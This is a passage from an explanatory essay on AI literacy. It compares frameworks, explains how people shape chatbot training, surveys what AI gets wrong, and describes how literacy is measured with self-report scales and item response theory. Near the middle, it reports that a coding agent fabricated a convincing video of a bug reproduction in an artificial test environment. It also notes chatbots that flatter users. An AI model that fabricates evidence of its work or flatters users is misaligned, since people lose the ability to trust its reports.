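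Pinski and Benlian also describe people's role in AI differently from Long and Magerko's 2020 list. The list's tenth competency is mostly about building a system, since it mentions programming, choosing models and fine-tuning them. Two of Pinski and Benlian's three questions on human actors compare people with AI at different tasks. The third, about which people are involved besides programmers, could cover the staff who label loans or review refusals, but doesn't mention them. Someone could meet both descriptions without knowing that these jobs exist.

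Including experience in the definition is harder to justify for lay people. The applicant has never designed an AI model, and it is the bank that uses this one. If she understands the decision, it would be odd to call her less literate for lacking experience. Experience may be more useful as a way of learning. In *Measuring AI Literacy of Future Knowledge Workers*, Hönigsberg, Mallek and colleagues (2025) gave an extended version of the questionnaire to 352 master's students at a French business school. They concluded that experience is linked to higher literacy through greater knowledge. This would fit the US surveys in which frequent chatbot users knew hardly more about AI than other people.

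The finding is weaker than it sounds. The students rated their own experience, knowledge and literacy in a single survey, which cannot show that one led to another. The questionnaire also measures overall literacy partly by asking people whether they are knowledgeable about the steps in AI decision-making. This is so similar to the questions about knowledge that the two scores were almost certain to be closely related.

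### The people behind a chatbot's answer

A chatbot has the same kinds of steps as the loan model, but more people work on it and their work is harder to see. Suppose the refused applicant asks a chatbot, "Can a bank turn me down without telling me why?"

The software splits her question into fragments and replaces each with a number, and the model converts these into a long list of numbers. This list is the chatbot's representation of her question, and it leaves out anything she did not type, such as the country she lives in. For the first fragment of the answer, the model might give "It" a probability of 0.40, "In" 0.25 and "Yes" 0.10. The software usually chooses partly at random, so it may pick "In" this time and "It" the next. There is no threshold, such as 0.70, that separates good answers from bad ones.

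Several groups of people shape these probabilities. Developers choose which web pages, books and other texts to train the model on. Writers, some of them specialists such as lawyers or programmers, compose sample answers for the model to imitate. Other workers compare pairs of answers and mark the one they prefer, following the company's guidelines. Developers often use these ratings to train a second model that predicts which answers people will prefer, and then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score highly. They also use AI models as raters, and automatic checks for subjects such as mathematics and programming, but people decide what both should reward.

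A rater might see two answers to the question about the bank, one stating confidently that a bank must always give its reasons and the other explaining that this depends on the country. A rater who knows little about banking law and has many pairs to get through might prefer the first because it is clearer. If enough raters do the same, training will make confident answers more likely, whether or not they are true. This resembles the bank's choice between two meanings of "repaid", although the bank's records at least concern something that happened, while a rating records what somebody thought of an answer.

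People continue to influence a chatbot after its release. Company staff write standing instructions that the software adds to each conversation, usually out of the user's sight, and they investigate complaints about harmful answers. In the Searchlight poll, 6% of US adults thought a human in the background was writing the chatbot's replies. They were wrong about the timing, because people had written examples and rated answers months earlier. Someone who correctly says that a chatbot predicts the next word may still not know that people rated its answers.

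### What newer frameworks keep and leave out

Frameworks for generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, tend to emphasise what users do. One example is the *Student Guide to AI Literacy*, from a joint task force on writing and AI set up by two US organisations, the Modern Language Association and the Conference on College Composition and Communication. It lists seven competencies. Students should understand the basics of how generative AI works, recognise that it differs fundamentally from human communication, know their institution's rules on ethical use, write prompts that produce useful results, evaluate those results, monitor their own learning while using the tools, and understand the potential harms.

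Two of these, prompting and monitoring one's own learning, reflect how much chatbots have changed since 2020. Neither is among Long and Magerko's competencies, and monitoring one's own learning matters more when a student can hand in an essay without having written it. However, the list drops most of the earlier material on how AI works. Its single entry on how generative AI works does not mention data, training or the people involved, so a teacher could cover it briefly or in depth.

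The U.S. Department of Labor (2026) issued its own framework on 13 February 2026, as voluntary guidance for training programmes. *The Department of Labor's Artificial Intelligence Literacy Framework* has five content areas: understanding AI principles, exploring uses, directing AI, evaluating its outputs and using it responsibly. Each area comes with five examples. Three of the 25 examples deal directly with how a system comes to behave as it does:

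- AI generates responses from statistical patterns, and the same input can lead to different outputs.
- Training builds a model from large datasets, while inference is the later use of the model to produce an output.
- Every AI system reflects human decisions about "data, goals and parameters".

These are well chosen. The last would help a loan applicant as much as a chatbot user, and it is more specific than Long and Magerko's entry on the human role because it includes goals. But the framework is mainly about generative AI, and nearly all the rest of it is written for people operating the tool. A loan officer could learn from it to apply his own judgement to a risk assessment, but the applicant would find little in it about how to question the result.

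The newest official framework gives more attention to mechanisms. On 18 June 2026, the European Commission and the OECD published the final version of *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI* (OECD / European Union, 2026), which sets out what pupils in primary and secondary schools should learn about AI. According to the Commission's announcement, *New AI Literacy Framework helps schools prepare learners*, AI literacy includes understanding how AI works as well as using AI tools. The framework has 19 competences in four domains (Engage with AI, Create with AI, Manage AI and Shape AI). Each competence has basic, intermediate and advanced levels.

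The first domain includes some knowledge of how AI works. Pupils learn to describe an AI system without attributing human abilities to it, and at the basic level they discuss why phrases such as "AI thinks" might mislead people. In Manage AI, pupils compare systems that follow rules with systems that learn patterns from data. In one suggested exercise, the class considers why sorting pictures of rubbish at random would be unreliable, then gives fixed criteria to a classmate who plays a robot. When a picture fits none of the criteria, pupils can see the weakness of rules, and they then consider how patterns in collected data might help. The exercise needs no computer and directly addresses the belief that programmers write all of an AI system's rules.

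Shape AI has the most technical content. Pupils decide what data they would collect to train a recycling sorter, and at the advanced level they evaluate how a dataset's size and biases affect a model. In one activity they vote for a class pet and compare the result with surveys of their year group and the whole school, to see how the answer changes with the data. A similar question for the toy bank is whether its past borrowers resemble its present applicants.

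However, Shape AI is the last domain. The German edition, *Lernende für das KI-Zeitalter befähigen* (OECD / European Union, 2026), explains that Shape AI is at the top of the diagram partly because it may need extra support and time. Schools that are short of both could easily leave it out. Their pupils would still learn in the first domain that training data can contain biases and that people can perpetuate these biases through how they design AI, but they might never practise choosing data themselves.

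The framework changed between the May 2025 draft, which drew comments from more than 2,000 people, and the final version. The European Union's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform describes a draft with 22 competences and a domain called "designing AI", which has since become Shape AI. AVID Open Access's *An AI Literacy Framework* lists five categories of knowledge in the draft, including one on how AI reshapes work and human roles. The final version has four and omits that one. Rowe (2026) reports that the final version puts more weight on reflection, well-being, and deciding when not to use AI.

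The exercises on datasets show that much of the technical part is still there, although the new name could suggest that it has become softer. The workers who label data or rate a chatbot's answers are less visible. *Your AILit Framework is Here!*, a summary Rostan wrote with the help of AI agents, lists labour practices among the things that AI systems reflect, under knowledge about human choices, but none of the 19 competences mentions these workers.

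| Framework | Intended for | How AI works | People's part in AI | Skill in use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long and Magerko | People without technical training | Nine of 17 competencies | Programming, choosing and fine-tuning models | Deciding when to use AI |
| Pinski and Benlian | Employees in different roles | Two of five dimensions | Who is involved, and what people do better or worse than AI | Experience of using and designing AI |
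| *Student Guide to AI Literacy* | Students | One general entry, and one on how AI differs from human communication | Not listed | Prompting, evaluating, monitoring one's learning |
| U.S. Department of Labor | Workers, job seekers and students | Part of one content area out of five | Decisions about data, goals and parameters | Most of the other four areas |
| OECD / European Union | School pupils | Parts of three domains, mainly the last | Choices about data and design | Mainly Create with AI and Manage AI |

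### How much mechanism does a non-programmer need?

None of these frameworks would require the loan applicant to build a model. Long and Magerko think users need a conceptual understanding of representations and a high-level understanding of how computers make decisions, but don't need to know how to implement either. The U.S. Department of Labor wants workers to have the vocabulary and mental models to understand today's tools, and says this "does not require technical mastery".

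These phrases do not specify how much a lay person should understand. The applicant could learn only that "a computer estimated my chance of repaying", or she could also learn about the three inputs, the points, the logistic function, or how training produced the points. European law does not specify this either. Since July 2026, companies that provide or use AI systems have had to take measures to "support the development" of AI literacy, as a policy brief by the think tank interface explains, but they decide which measures are appropriate.

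In his dissertation, Pinski leaves open how deeply lay people should understand AI and calls for research into which technical details help non-expert adults and which get in the way. He suggests that knowing how AI works might make people more comfortable by removing some of its mystery, or less comfortable by confusing them. The studies behind Pinski and Benlian's model and Long and Magerko's list did not compare people who had learned different amounts about AI, so neither framework shows at what point learning more stops helping.

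Knowledge of how AI works may stay useful longer than advice on using a particular tool, which is one reason to teach more of it. Long and Magerko wrote about data, training and human choices more than two years before ChatGPT appeared, and those competencies still apply to chatbots in 2026. Prompting tips may date faster, because developers keep changing their models to need less careful instructions. Knowing how AI works also helps people who are affected by a system they never use, for whom prompting skills are irrelevant.

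But the benefits shrink as the detail increases. The applicant would gain very little from learning the logistic function, since she could not use it to change her score or decide whether the score was fair. Learning formulas also takes time that a lay person could spend learning to check an answer or appeal against a refusal.

A comparison with financial literacy seems to support teaching lay people less about AI. To choose between two one-year loans of 10,000, a borrower needs to know that 8% interest will cost her about 800 and 12% about 1,200, and what happens if she misses a payment. She does not need to know how the bank raises its money or calculates its risks. On this view, a lay person could use AI sensibly if she knew that a score is an estimate, that a chatbot can be wrong, and how to get a decision reviewed.

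Borrowers can rely on information that people facing an AI system often lack, which weakens the comparison. Many countries require lenders to state the cost of a loan as a standard yearly rate, so a borrower can compare offers with simple arithmetic. The applicant, however, may never see her score of 0.62 or the threshold of 0.70, and another bank's model might use different inputs and predict a different outcome. To work out what probably happened, she needs to know that such systems have inputs, training records and a threshold.

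More knowledge would not be enough on its own. If the bank refuses to say which inputs it used, knowing that there were inputs only lets her ask about them. Better disclosure would also help. One existing form is the model card, a short document in which developers describe a system's training data, intended uses and limitations. In the OECD / European Union framework, pupils read model cards at the basic level of Shape AI. But a model card is useful only to someone who knows why training data matters.

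A reasonable way to decide how much to teach is to ask what a person could do with each piece of knowledge. If the applicant knows that the form turned her working life into a single number, she can check that number. If she knows that the model learned from past borrowers, she can ask whether the bank tested it on people like her. If she knows that managers set the threshold, she can complain about it to them rather than to the software's developers, who cannot help. Chatbot users who know about the raters have a reason not to mistake a pleasant, confident answer for a reliable one. By this standard, the steps of machine learning and the people involved at each step are worth teaching to almost everyone, but the formulas are not. This is only an argument, though, and an experiment might show that people do equally well with a shorter list of warnings.

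What a lay person should understand also depends on their role. Passlack, Hammerschmidt and Posegga (2025), in *With Great Power Comes Great Responsibility*, interviewed 28 people from five groups of knowledge workers. They argue for a "role-ability fit", in which people have the abilities their responsibilities require, and they describe AI literacy as a toolbox, with different situations requiring different combinations of tools. The officer who reviews refusals at the toy bank can reverse them, so he needs to know more than the applicants do. He should know how often people who scored 0.62 have repaid, which kinds of borrower are rare in the records, and which facts the form leaves out.

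## What should people know about what AI cannot do?

A loan officer who knows which borrowers are rare in the bank's records knows one of the limits of the bank's model. Long and Magerko expect everyone to have similar knowledge. Their fifth competency is the ability to identify which problems AI handles well and which are harder for it, and to use this to decide when to rely on AI and when on human skills. It is probably the hardest of their 17 competencies to write down, because the problems that AI handles badly have changed since 2020, while the steps of machine learning are much the same.

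### A sentence from 2020

Long and Magerko illustrated the competency with the AI of the time, which did well at repetitive work, finding patterns in big datasets and making decisions in controlled environments. People were still better at "most tasks requiring creativity, emotion, knowledge transfer, and social interaction".

In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, and the company published the proof in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. OpenAI has also reported new results on long-standing problems in geometry, cryptography and complexity theory. Mathematics is arguably a controlled environment with fixed rules, but persuasion is not. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) reports that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three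 times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

Winning a donation is only one kind of social interaction, and people still have a large advantage in some areas. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a review of where people still do better, cites a finding that robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks. But a pupil who memorised the 2020 sentence would now be badly misled about creativity and at least partly wrong about social interaction. The competency has not gone out of date because it names no particular limits, but that also means it gives a teacher little to teach.

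Lists of specific failures can go out of date even faster. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) describes a chess endgame that gave trouble to a coding agent, a program that works through a task on a computer by itself. The article concedes that a newer model might manage the endgame, perhaps by the time the article appears. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's own coding agents complete research tasks without human help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), their estimated success rate on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours rose from 13% in March to 35% in October. OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have assigned different tasks by then, so the rise does not measure ability alone.

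Performance can also get worse. The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026) cites tests by NewsGuard, a company that monitors misinformation. Ten leading chatbots made false claims in response to 35% of its news prompts in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Sometimes the test is at fault. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a programming test for AI, are broken.

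Some more general statements about AI's limits have lasted better, though not all equally well.

### Uneven performance

Researchers often describe AI's abilities as a "jagged frontier", because AI can fail at tasks people find easy and succeed at tasks they find hard. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) cites a 2023 field experiment in which AI substantially improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that looked similar.

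The models have changed since 2023, but their performance is still uneven. Between August and mid-October 2026, OpenAI's agents succeeded at an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users. An engineer might also find the coding harder, so these figures alone don't prove that the frontier is jagged. But they do show that a single success rate for "AI research" would be a poor guide to performance on either task.

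*Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) traces some of this unevenness to the way neural networks learn. The researchers built a task with two stages whose rules they knew exactly. The first stage added up numbers in five slots on a board. The second used the category of one of those sums, and a setting carried over from earlier boards, to set the probability of each category on the next board. They trained networks only on the second stage. The networks learned the addition only partly along the way, and the gaps explained some of their failures at prediction. Large models may acquire skills with similar gaps, although an experiment on one artificial task cannot show that they do.

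Accuracy also varies between products. In October 2026 the Dewey Square Group put real voters' questions about the US midterm elections to seven chatbots and search tools, on behalf of the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. McQue (2026) reported the results for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. Accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question. Claude was wrong one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. Anthropic, which makes Claude, objected that some safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but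 the nonprofit said it had found comparable results on the website.

Other tests before the midterms produced higher figures. In September, *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reported on a study in which nearly a third of answers about voting were incomplete or outdated. In May, *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) described another in which nearly 36% of answers about elections contained at least one factual error. The studies used different questions and counted different things as failures, so the lower figure in September doesn't show that chatbots improved over the summer, and a lay person would gain little from memorising an error rate.

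An AI system's good answer to one question is weak evidence that it will answer the next one well, even if the two questions look alike. This has been true of several generations of models and is worth teaching.

### Fluent errors

When *Washington Post* reporters asked Claude for a voter guide for an address in Wyoming, it replied "Here's what I can confirm" and listed two people as US Senate candidates who were actually running for state treasurer and superintendent of public instruction. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) analysed more than 3,000 such guides from six chatbots. Of these, 48% did not name the voter's congressional district, and 22% of the rest named the wrong one. ChatGPT, Google AI Mode and Perplexity made the fewest errors, but only because they usually left the district out.

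Most of what chatbots write may still be true, so teaching people that chatbots are usually wrong would be a mistake. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), chatbots debunked false stories about three-quarters of the time. One expert told NPR that a teacher would be "ecstatic" if three-quarters of a class managed this with a search engine.

Good writing still does not help a reader tell true answers from false ones. Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions about voting and gets 14 wrong. If all 100 answers are equally clear and confident, a reader who believes every one will usually be right, but she can't identify the 14 wrong ones by their style. Better models make fewer errors, though the remaining ones aren't necessarily easier to spot.

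### Where the facts come from

Under Long and Magerko's competencies on data, people learn that an AI system's outputs depend on the data it learned from. A chatbot's outputs in 2026 also depend on what it finds online. Schaul and Duncan traced a ChatGPT error about Burke County, Georgia, to a website that placed the county in the wrong congressional district. The site labelled much of its content as AI-generated, and the man who runs it, who called himself "just a guy with a laptop," was surprised that ChatGPT had cited it. Bot Mutiny reports a similar weakness in the seven-chatbot test, where questions that repeated opponents' attacks on a candidate generally led chatbots to less trustworthy sources.

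This dependence will remain as models improve, because facts about this year's ballot have to come from an outside source. Lay people can also act on this knowledge by checking which sites the chatbot cites.

The rule that AI does worse on cases unlike its training data is harder to apply. It works for the toy bank, whose records include few self-employed borrowers. But Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) point out in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* that large language models can do far more than answer the kinds of questions in their training. No training data contained a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, since nobody had found one. Users also rarely know what is in the data, so they can't tell whether a question is unusual for the model.

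Recent changes are an exception, because users can recognise them without seeing the training data. Google's AI Mode told the *Post* that Representative Steny Hoyer of Maryland was facing a Republican challenger, although Hoyer had announced his retirement in January.

### Scores about people

The loan applicant's score of 0.62 is an estimate of the share of people like her who would repay, and a better model would still produce an estimate. Suppose the bank starts asking for monthly savings, and of 100 applicants who all scored 0.62, 50 now score 0.90 and 50 score 0.34. If the estimates are accurate, 62 of the 100 would still repay (45 from the first group and 17 from the second). The bank can now do better by lending only to the first group, but about five of those borrowers will default, and about 17 of the people it refuses would have repaid.

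With more data, the bank might be able to move many scores closer to 0 or 1, but it still could not know in January that a borrower will lose her job in June. This is the limit of AI that depends least on the state of the technology, because it comes from predicting something that has not happened yet.

### Can people tell where a model will fail?

People need some sense of when a model is likely to be wrong. Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 predictions from people recruited online. Each person estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in subjects ranging from law to arithmetic.

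With most random pairs of questions, seeing a model's answer to the first did not change people's estimates of how it would do on the second. When it did, they seemed to generalise much as they would about a person. A wrong answer about chemistry was likely to change their view of how the model would do on metabolism, and a mistake on an easy question lowered their expectations for a hard one. Language models did not always fit these expectations. Llama-2 70B, a model from 2023, worked out a player's position after some swaps in one soccer puzzle, but failed on another with almost the same wording.

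For this reason, a more capable model can produce more errors in use. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can also do multivariable calculus but not simpler single-variable calculus. A user might give the first model only arithmetic and get no wrong answers. If she saw the second solve a hard calculus problem, she might trust it with all her mathematics, including the single-variable calculus it can't do.

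To see whether real models have this problem, Vafa and colleagues trained a program on the survey answers to estimate what people would believe about a model. They then scored eight models on how well their performance matched those beliefs. If *b* is a person's belief that an answer will be right, from 0 to 1, then a right answer earns *b* and a wrong one earns α(1 − *b*), where α sets how much misplaced confidence matters. At α = 1, which suits someone who relies on a model whenever it seems more likely right than wrong, GPT-4 had the best score (0.569, after rescaling so that 1 is the maximum). At α = 99, which suits someone who needs to be 99% sure, GPT-4 had the worst score (0.379), but the difference was small, since the best was only 0.392. The models are also old, and the beliefs are the program's estimates.

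Other research also suggests that people judge AI too much by human standards:

- *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expected an AI system's abilities to go together, even after seeing evidence that they did not. People also tended to overestimate AI's performance compared with their own.
- In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), people predicted which choices GPT-4o would make on a user's behalf. On average, their predictions were closer to the choices people made than to GPT-4o's.
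- Participants in *Neural Transparency* (2025) predicted how a chatbot would behave from the instructions they had given it themselves. They underestimated how much it would flatter and agree with its user.

People rely less on an AI tool when they have seen it make more errors. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 US adults an AI tool attempting ten diagrams. Each participant saw one, three or five errors, on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with each success earning 50 cents. The average bid fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. Someone who expected the same success rate to continue should have bid up to 45 cents after one error (0.9 × 50) and 25 after five, so bids fell much less than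 the success rate did. However, participants had to write their own prompts and may have doubted their ability to write good ones.

Anthis and colleagues expected errors on easy diagrams to put people off more than errors on hard ones, because they are more surprising. People bid 23 cents after easy errors and 25 cents after hard ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may accept a tool with odd limits if the limits are clear. A calculator does arithmetic better than any person but can't hold a conversation, and people don't find this confusing. A chatbot's limits are much harder to learn, partly because they can change with every new model.

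### Confidence figures and warnings

Users would have less need to predict failures if the system flagged them. A chatbot could print a confidence figure beside each answer, but this helps only if the figure tends to be lower for wrong answers than for right ones. In the example with 14 wrong answers in 100, a chatbot that printed "86% sure" every time would be accurate on average but wouldn't help users decide which answers to check.

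The confidence that language models state has often been too high and a poor guide to their accuracy. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites a 2024 study in which models mostly stated confidence between 80% and 100%, regardless of how accurate they were. *SciPredict* (2026) tested whether models could predict the results of scientific experiments. Human experts rated how feasible each prediction was, and their ratings tracked the models' accuracy much more reliably than the models' own ratings did. This suggests that people can sometimes tell where a model will fail, but the raters were scientists, so the finding may not apply to lay people.

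Warnings have similar problems. In the *Post*'s test, chatbots typically included a notice that the guide could be wrong or a suggestion to use a state website, but often below a long and partly incorrect answer. Jevin West, who co-founded a centre at the University of Washington that studies misinformation, told the *Post* that disclaimers have limited effect, but he thought that ChatGPT and Claude's separate links to a trusted website were a step in the right direction. These are an expert's opinions, not experimental results. Still, users can't work out which answers to doubt from a warning that appears under both right and wrong ones.

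A chatbot's refusal is also an unreliable guide to its limits. When NPR asked Grok whom to vote for, its first response was "I can't and won't tell you", but it produced a list of candidates after a follow-up question.

### Checking instead of memorising

Since AI's limits change and people predict them badly, it may be better to teach people to check answers than to teach them what AI gets wrong. A habit of checking works with any model, including future ones. Voters who checked would have caught many of the errors in the voter guides, because states run websites where they can look up what is on their ballot.

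The main objection is that checking often requires knowledge a lay person lacks. *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding* describes how Luu, an experienced programmer, asked a coding agent which change to a program had introduced a bug. The agent first named a change from outside the dates he had given, an error anyone could have noticed. Later it produced a convincing video of the feature working before a certain change and failing after it. Luu felt something was wrong, tried to reproduce the bug by hand, and found that the agent had fabricated the video in an artificial test environment. Few people without his experience would have known how to do that. OpenAI similarly warned that GPT-5 could produce plausible but false citations and proofs, and that expert oversight remained essential.

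Checking also takes time, and many people use chatbots to save it. One voter told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that he had neither the time nor the wish to do the research he used to do. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026) found that people misjudge how much time AI saves them, so they may overestimate how much time they have to spare. Some use AI to do the checking. In a poll reported by the newsletter Anchor Change, 43% of voters who had used AI for political information, or might do so, said they would use it to fact-check claims.

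These objections are strongest when checking an answer requires judgement, as with a proof or a diagnosis. A lay person then needs to recognise that she can't check the answer herself and find someone who can. When a reliable record exists, as with a registration deadline, she only needs to know where to look and to think it worth the trouble. General knowledge of AI's limits can help her decide whether to look. If she knows that a confident answer may have come from an amateur's website, she has a reason to take two minutes to check the official one.

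No official source lists the right score for the loan applicant, so she can check only the facts on her form.

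## How is AI literacy measured?

Researchers score AI literacy in two ways so that they can compare people, or compare the same person before and after a course. On a self-report scale, people rate their own knowledge or ability, while a performance test has right and wrong answers. *A systematic review of AI literacy scales* (Lintner, 2024) found 13 self-report scales and only three performance tests that researchers had published and checked statistically by June 2024. The two methods give such different results that a finding about "AI literacy" is hard to interpret without knowing which one produced it.

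### Asking people to rate themselves

The Artificial Intelligence Literacy Scale (AILS), by Wang and colleagues, has 12 statements that people rate from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 7 ("strongly agree"). *AI anxiety and AI dependence among undergraduates*, a study that used the scale, gives examples such as "I can distinguish between smart devices and non-smart devices" and "I can use AI applications or products to improve my work efficiency".

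Other scales work in much the same way but cover different things. In *MAILS* (Carolus, Koch and colleagues, 2023), people rate themselves from 0 to 10 on statements such as "I can develop new AI applications". Pinski and Benlian's scale has 13 statements, one of which begins "I have experience in interaction with different types of AI". Laupichler and colleagues wrote SNAIL, the second longest of the four adult scales below, for people who are not AI experts.

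| Scale | Statements | What they cover | First sample | Internal consistency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SNAIL | 31 | Technical understanding, critical appraisal, practical application | 415 adults | Good |
| AILS | 12 | Awareness, usage, evaluation, ethics | 325 people | 0.83 |
| MAILS | 34 | Using, understanding and detecting AI; ethics; creating AI; solving problems and learning; resisting persuasion and managing emotions | 300 German-speaking adults | 0.66 to 0.93, depending on the part |
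| Pinski and Benlian | 13 | Knowledge of the technology, the people and the steps; experience of using and designing AI | 50 people | Good, on weaker evidence |

The figures in the last column are Cronbach's alphas, and the verdicts without figures are Lintner's. Alpha measures how closely people's answers to different statements correlate. If a scale has *k* statements and the average correlation between them is *r*, alpha is roughly *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). For the 12 statements of AILS, an alpha of 0.83 corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.29. Researchers usually want an alpha of at least 0.70.

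A high alpha means that the statements measure something in common, but this could be confidence. If self-assured people agree with everything and modest people agree with very little, alpha will be high even when both groups know the same amount.

A scale written by experts can also work poorly for lay people. On 14 of SNAIL's 31 statements, more than 15% of the first sample chose the lowest rating, so the scale can't distinguish well between people at that end, some of whom may know a little and others nothing. *The Six-Facet Artificial Intelligence Literacy Questionnaire (SFAILQ)*, which presents a newer scale, criticises SNAIL for leaving out ethics.

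Carolus and colleagues still make a serious case for self-report. They draw on the theory of planned behaviour, which holds that people's belief that they can do something helps determine whether they try. A teacher who knows plenty about AI but doubts herself may never use it in class, and her test score would not reveal this. Self-ratings may therefore be more useful than test scores for predicting which employees will take up a new tool.

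Self-rating is much less useful for finding out what people have learned. Someone who finishes a course may rate herself higher because she knows more, or only because she has just spent hours on the subject. She may even rate herself lower because she has discovered how much there is to know. One version of SNAIL tries to correct for this by asking people after the course to rate both their present and their earlier knowledge, so that they apply the same standard to both. However, this still requires them to judge their own knowledge correctly.

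### Testing what people know

Marie Hornberger and colleagues developed one of the first performance tests with 1,286 students in Germany in 2022. They wrote its 30 multiple-choice questions and one sorting task to fit Long and Magerko's list of competencies. In *A multinational assessment of AI literacy among university students* (2025), Hornberger, Bewersdorff and colleagues gave an updated 30-question version to 1,465 students in Germany, the UK and the US.

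The students got 15 of the 30 questions right on average. Someone who guessed every time would get about 7.5, since nearly all the questions have four options. If students guessed whenever they did not know, they knew roughly 10 of the answers and guessed another 5 correctly.

Hornberger and colleagues also checked whether each question was equally hard for students of the same ability in different countries. The only two that differed were a question on knowledge representations, which was easier for the Germans, and one on ethical principles, which was easier for the British and Americans. They removed both, leaving 28 questions.

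A test of that length takes about 12 minutes, which is long for a survey that also covers other subjects. Hornberger, Bewersdorff and colleagues cut it to 10 questions and under 5 minutes in *Development and validation of a short AI literacy test (AILIT-S)*. They chose the questions using half of the students' answers and checked the result on the other half. Alpha fell from 0.74 to 0.61. It would have fallen to about 0.50 with 10 typical questions, but they favoured those that best separated strong students from weak ones. Scores on the short test correlate at 0.91 with scores on the long one, partly because the long test contains the same 10 questions. They recommend the short version only for comparing groups, since it is too imprecise to judge one person.

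Two other tests include generative AI. In *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy*, Markus, Carolus and Wienrich (2025) collected 282 questions from earlier tests and online courses. They removed some and added others to reach 107, then gave these to 514 German speakers. The 51 questions they kept form a test called AICOS. *GLAT* (Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues, 2024) presents a 20-question test for university students that covers only generative AI.

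| Test | Questions | Sample | Alpha |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hornberger and colleagues, long version | 28 | 1,465 students in three countries | 0.74 |
| AILIT-S | 10 | Half of the same students | 0.61 |
| AICOS | 51 | 514 German-speaking adults | 0.83 |
| GLAT | 20 | 355 students | 0.80 |

Some AICOS questions are simple requests for a definition, such as "What is a 'prompt'?" Others describe a situation. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *How to Assess AI Literacy*, published a question of this second kind from their own test for Taiwanese schoolteachers. It concerns a chatbot's "temperature", a setting that makes its choice of words more or less random, and four tasks related to a video game:

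- A. Brainstorming new costumes for the characters
- B. Writing a detailed guide to the game's maps
- C. Listing every character's abilities
- D. Writing step-by-step instructions for winning a match

Teachers had to choose which of four tasks best suits a high temperature. The answer is A, because varied word choices help with brainstorming, while the other three tasks need accuracy. The question is about a practical decision, but a teacher who doesn't know this meaning of "temperature" could get it wrong even if they know that a chatbot's creative suggestions need less checking than its facts.

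Zhang and colleagues make a similar complaint about GLAT, which includes questions about tokenization (splitting text into fragments) and retrieval-augmented generation (having a model work from documents that a search has found). They argue that teachers who miss these questions may simply not know the terms. Readers can judge for themselves by taking EdUHK's *Self-Test for AI Literacy*, a public adaptation of GLAT.

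### From answers to a score

The simplest score is the number of right answers, but this gives a lucky guess on a hard question the same value as a right answer that someone knew. Most of these tests therefore come with a statistical model from item response theory, which relates a person's ability to the probability of answering each question correctly. AICOS and Hornberger and colleagues' tests use the three-parameter model:

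P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

P is the probability that a particular person gets a particular question right. The other letters mean the following:

- θ (theta) is the person's ability. Zero is usually the average of the people tested, and 1 is about one standard deviation above it, higher than roughly 84% of them.
- b is the question's difficulty, on the same scale as θ.
- a is its discrimination, which determines how steeply the probability rises as ability increases.
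- c is the probability that someone with very little ability gets it right, mostly by guessing.

Suppose a question has a = 1.2, b = 0 and c = 0.25. For a person of average ability, θ − b is 0 and exp(0) is 1, so P = 0.25 + 0.75/2, or about 0.63. For someone at θ = −1, exp(1.2) is 3.32 and P = 0.25 + 0.75/4.32, or about 0.42. For someone at θ = 1, exp(−1.2) is 0.30 and P = 0.25 + 0.75/1.30, or about 0.83. Even the weakest of the three has a fair chance of answering correctly, so a researcher can learn little about a person's ability from one answer.

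Markus and colleagues describe b as the ability at which a person has a 50% chance of answering correctly. This is true only when c is zero. In the example, a person whose ability equals b has a 63% chance. The description is correct for their question about prompts, for which they estimated a = 1.00, b = −1.45 and c = 0. A person of average ability in their sample had an 81% chance of answering that question correctly.

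To score someone, software looks for the value of θ that best fits all her answers. Suppose two people take a test of three questions, with difficulties of −1.5, 0 and 1.5 and the same a and c as before. Both get two right. The first misses the hard question, and the second misses the easy one. Multiplying the probabilities of their answers gives the likelihood of each pattern at different abilities:

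| Ability (θ) | Misses only the hard question | Misses only the easy question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | 0.22 | 0.032 |
| 0 | 0.36 | 0.024 |
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.015 |

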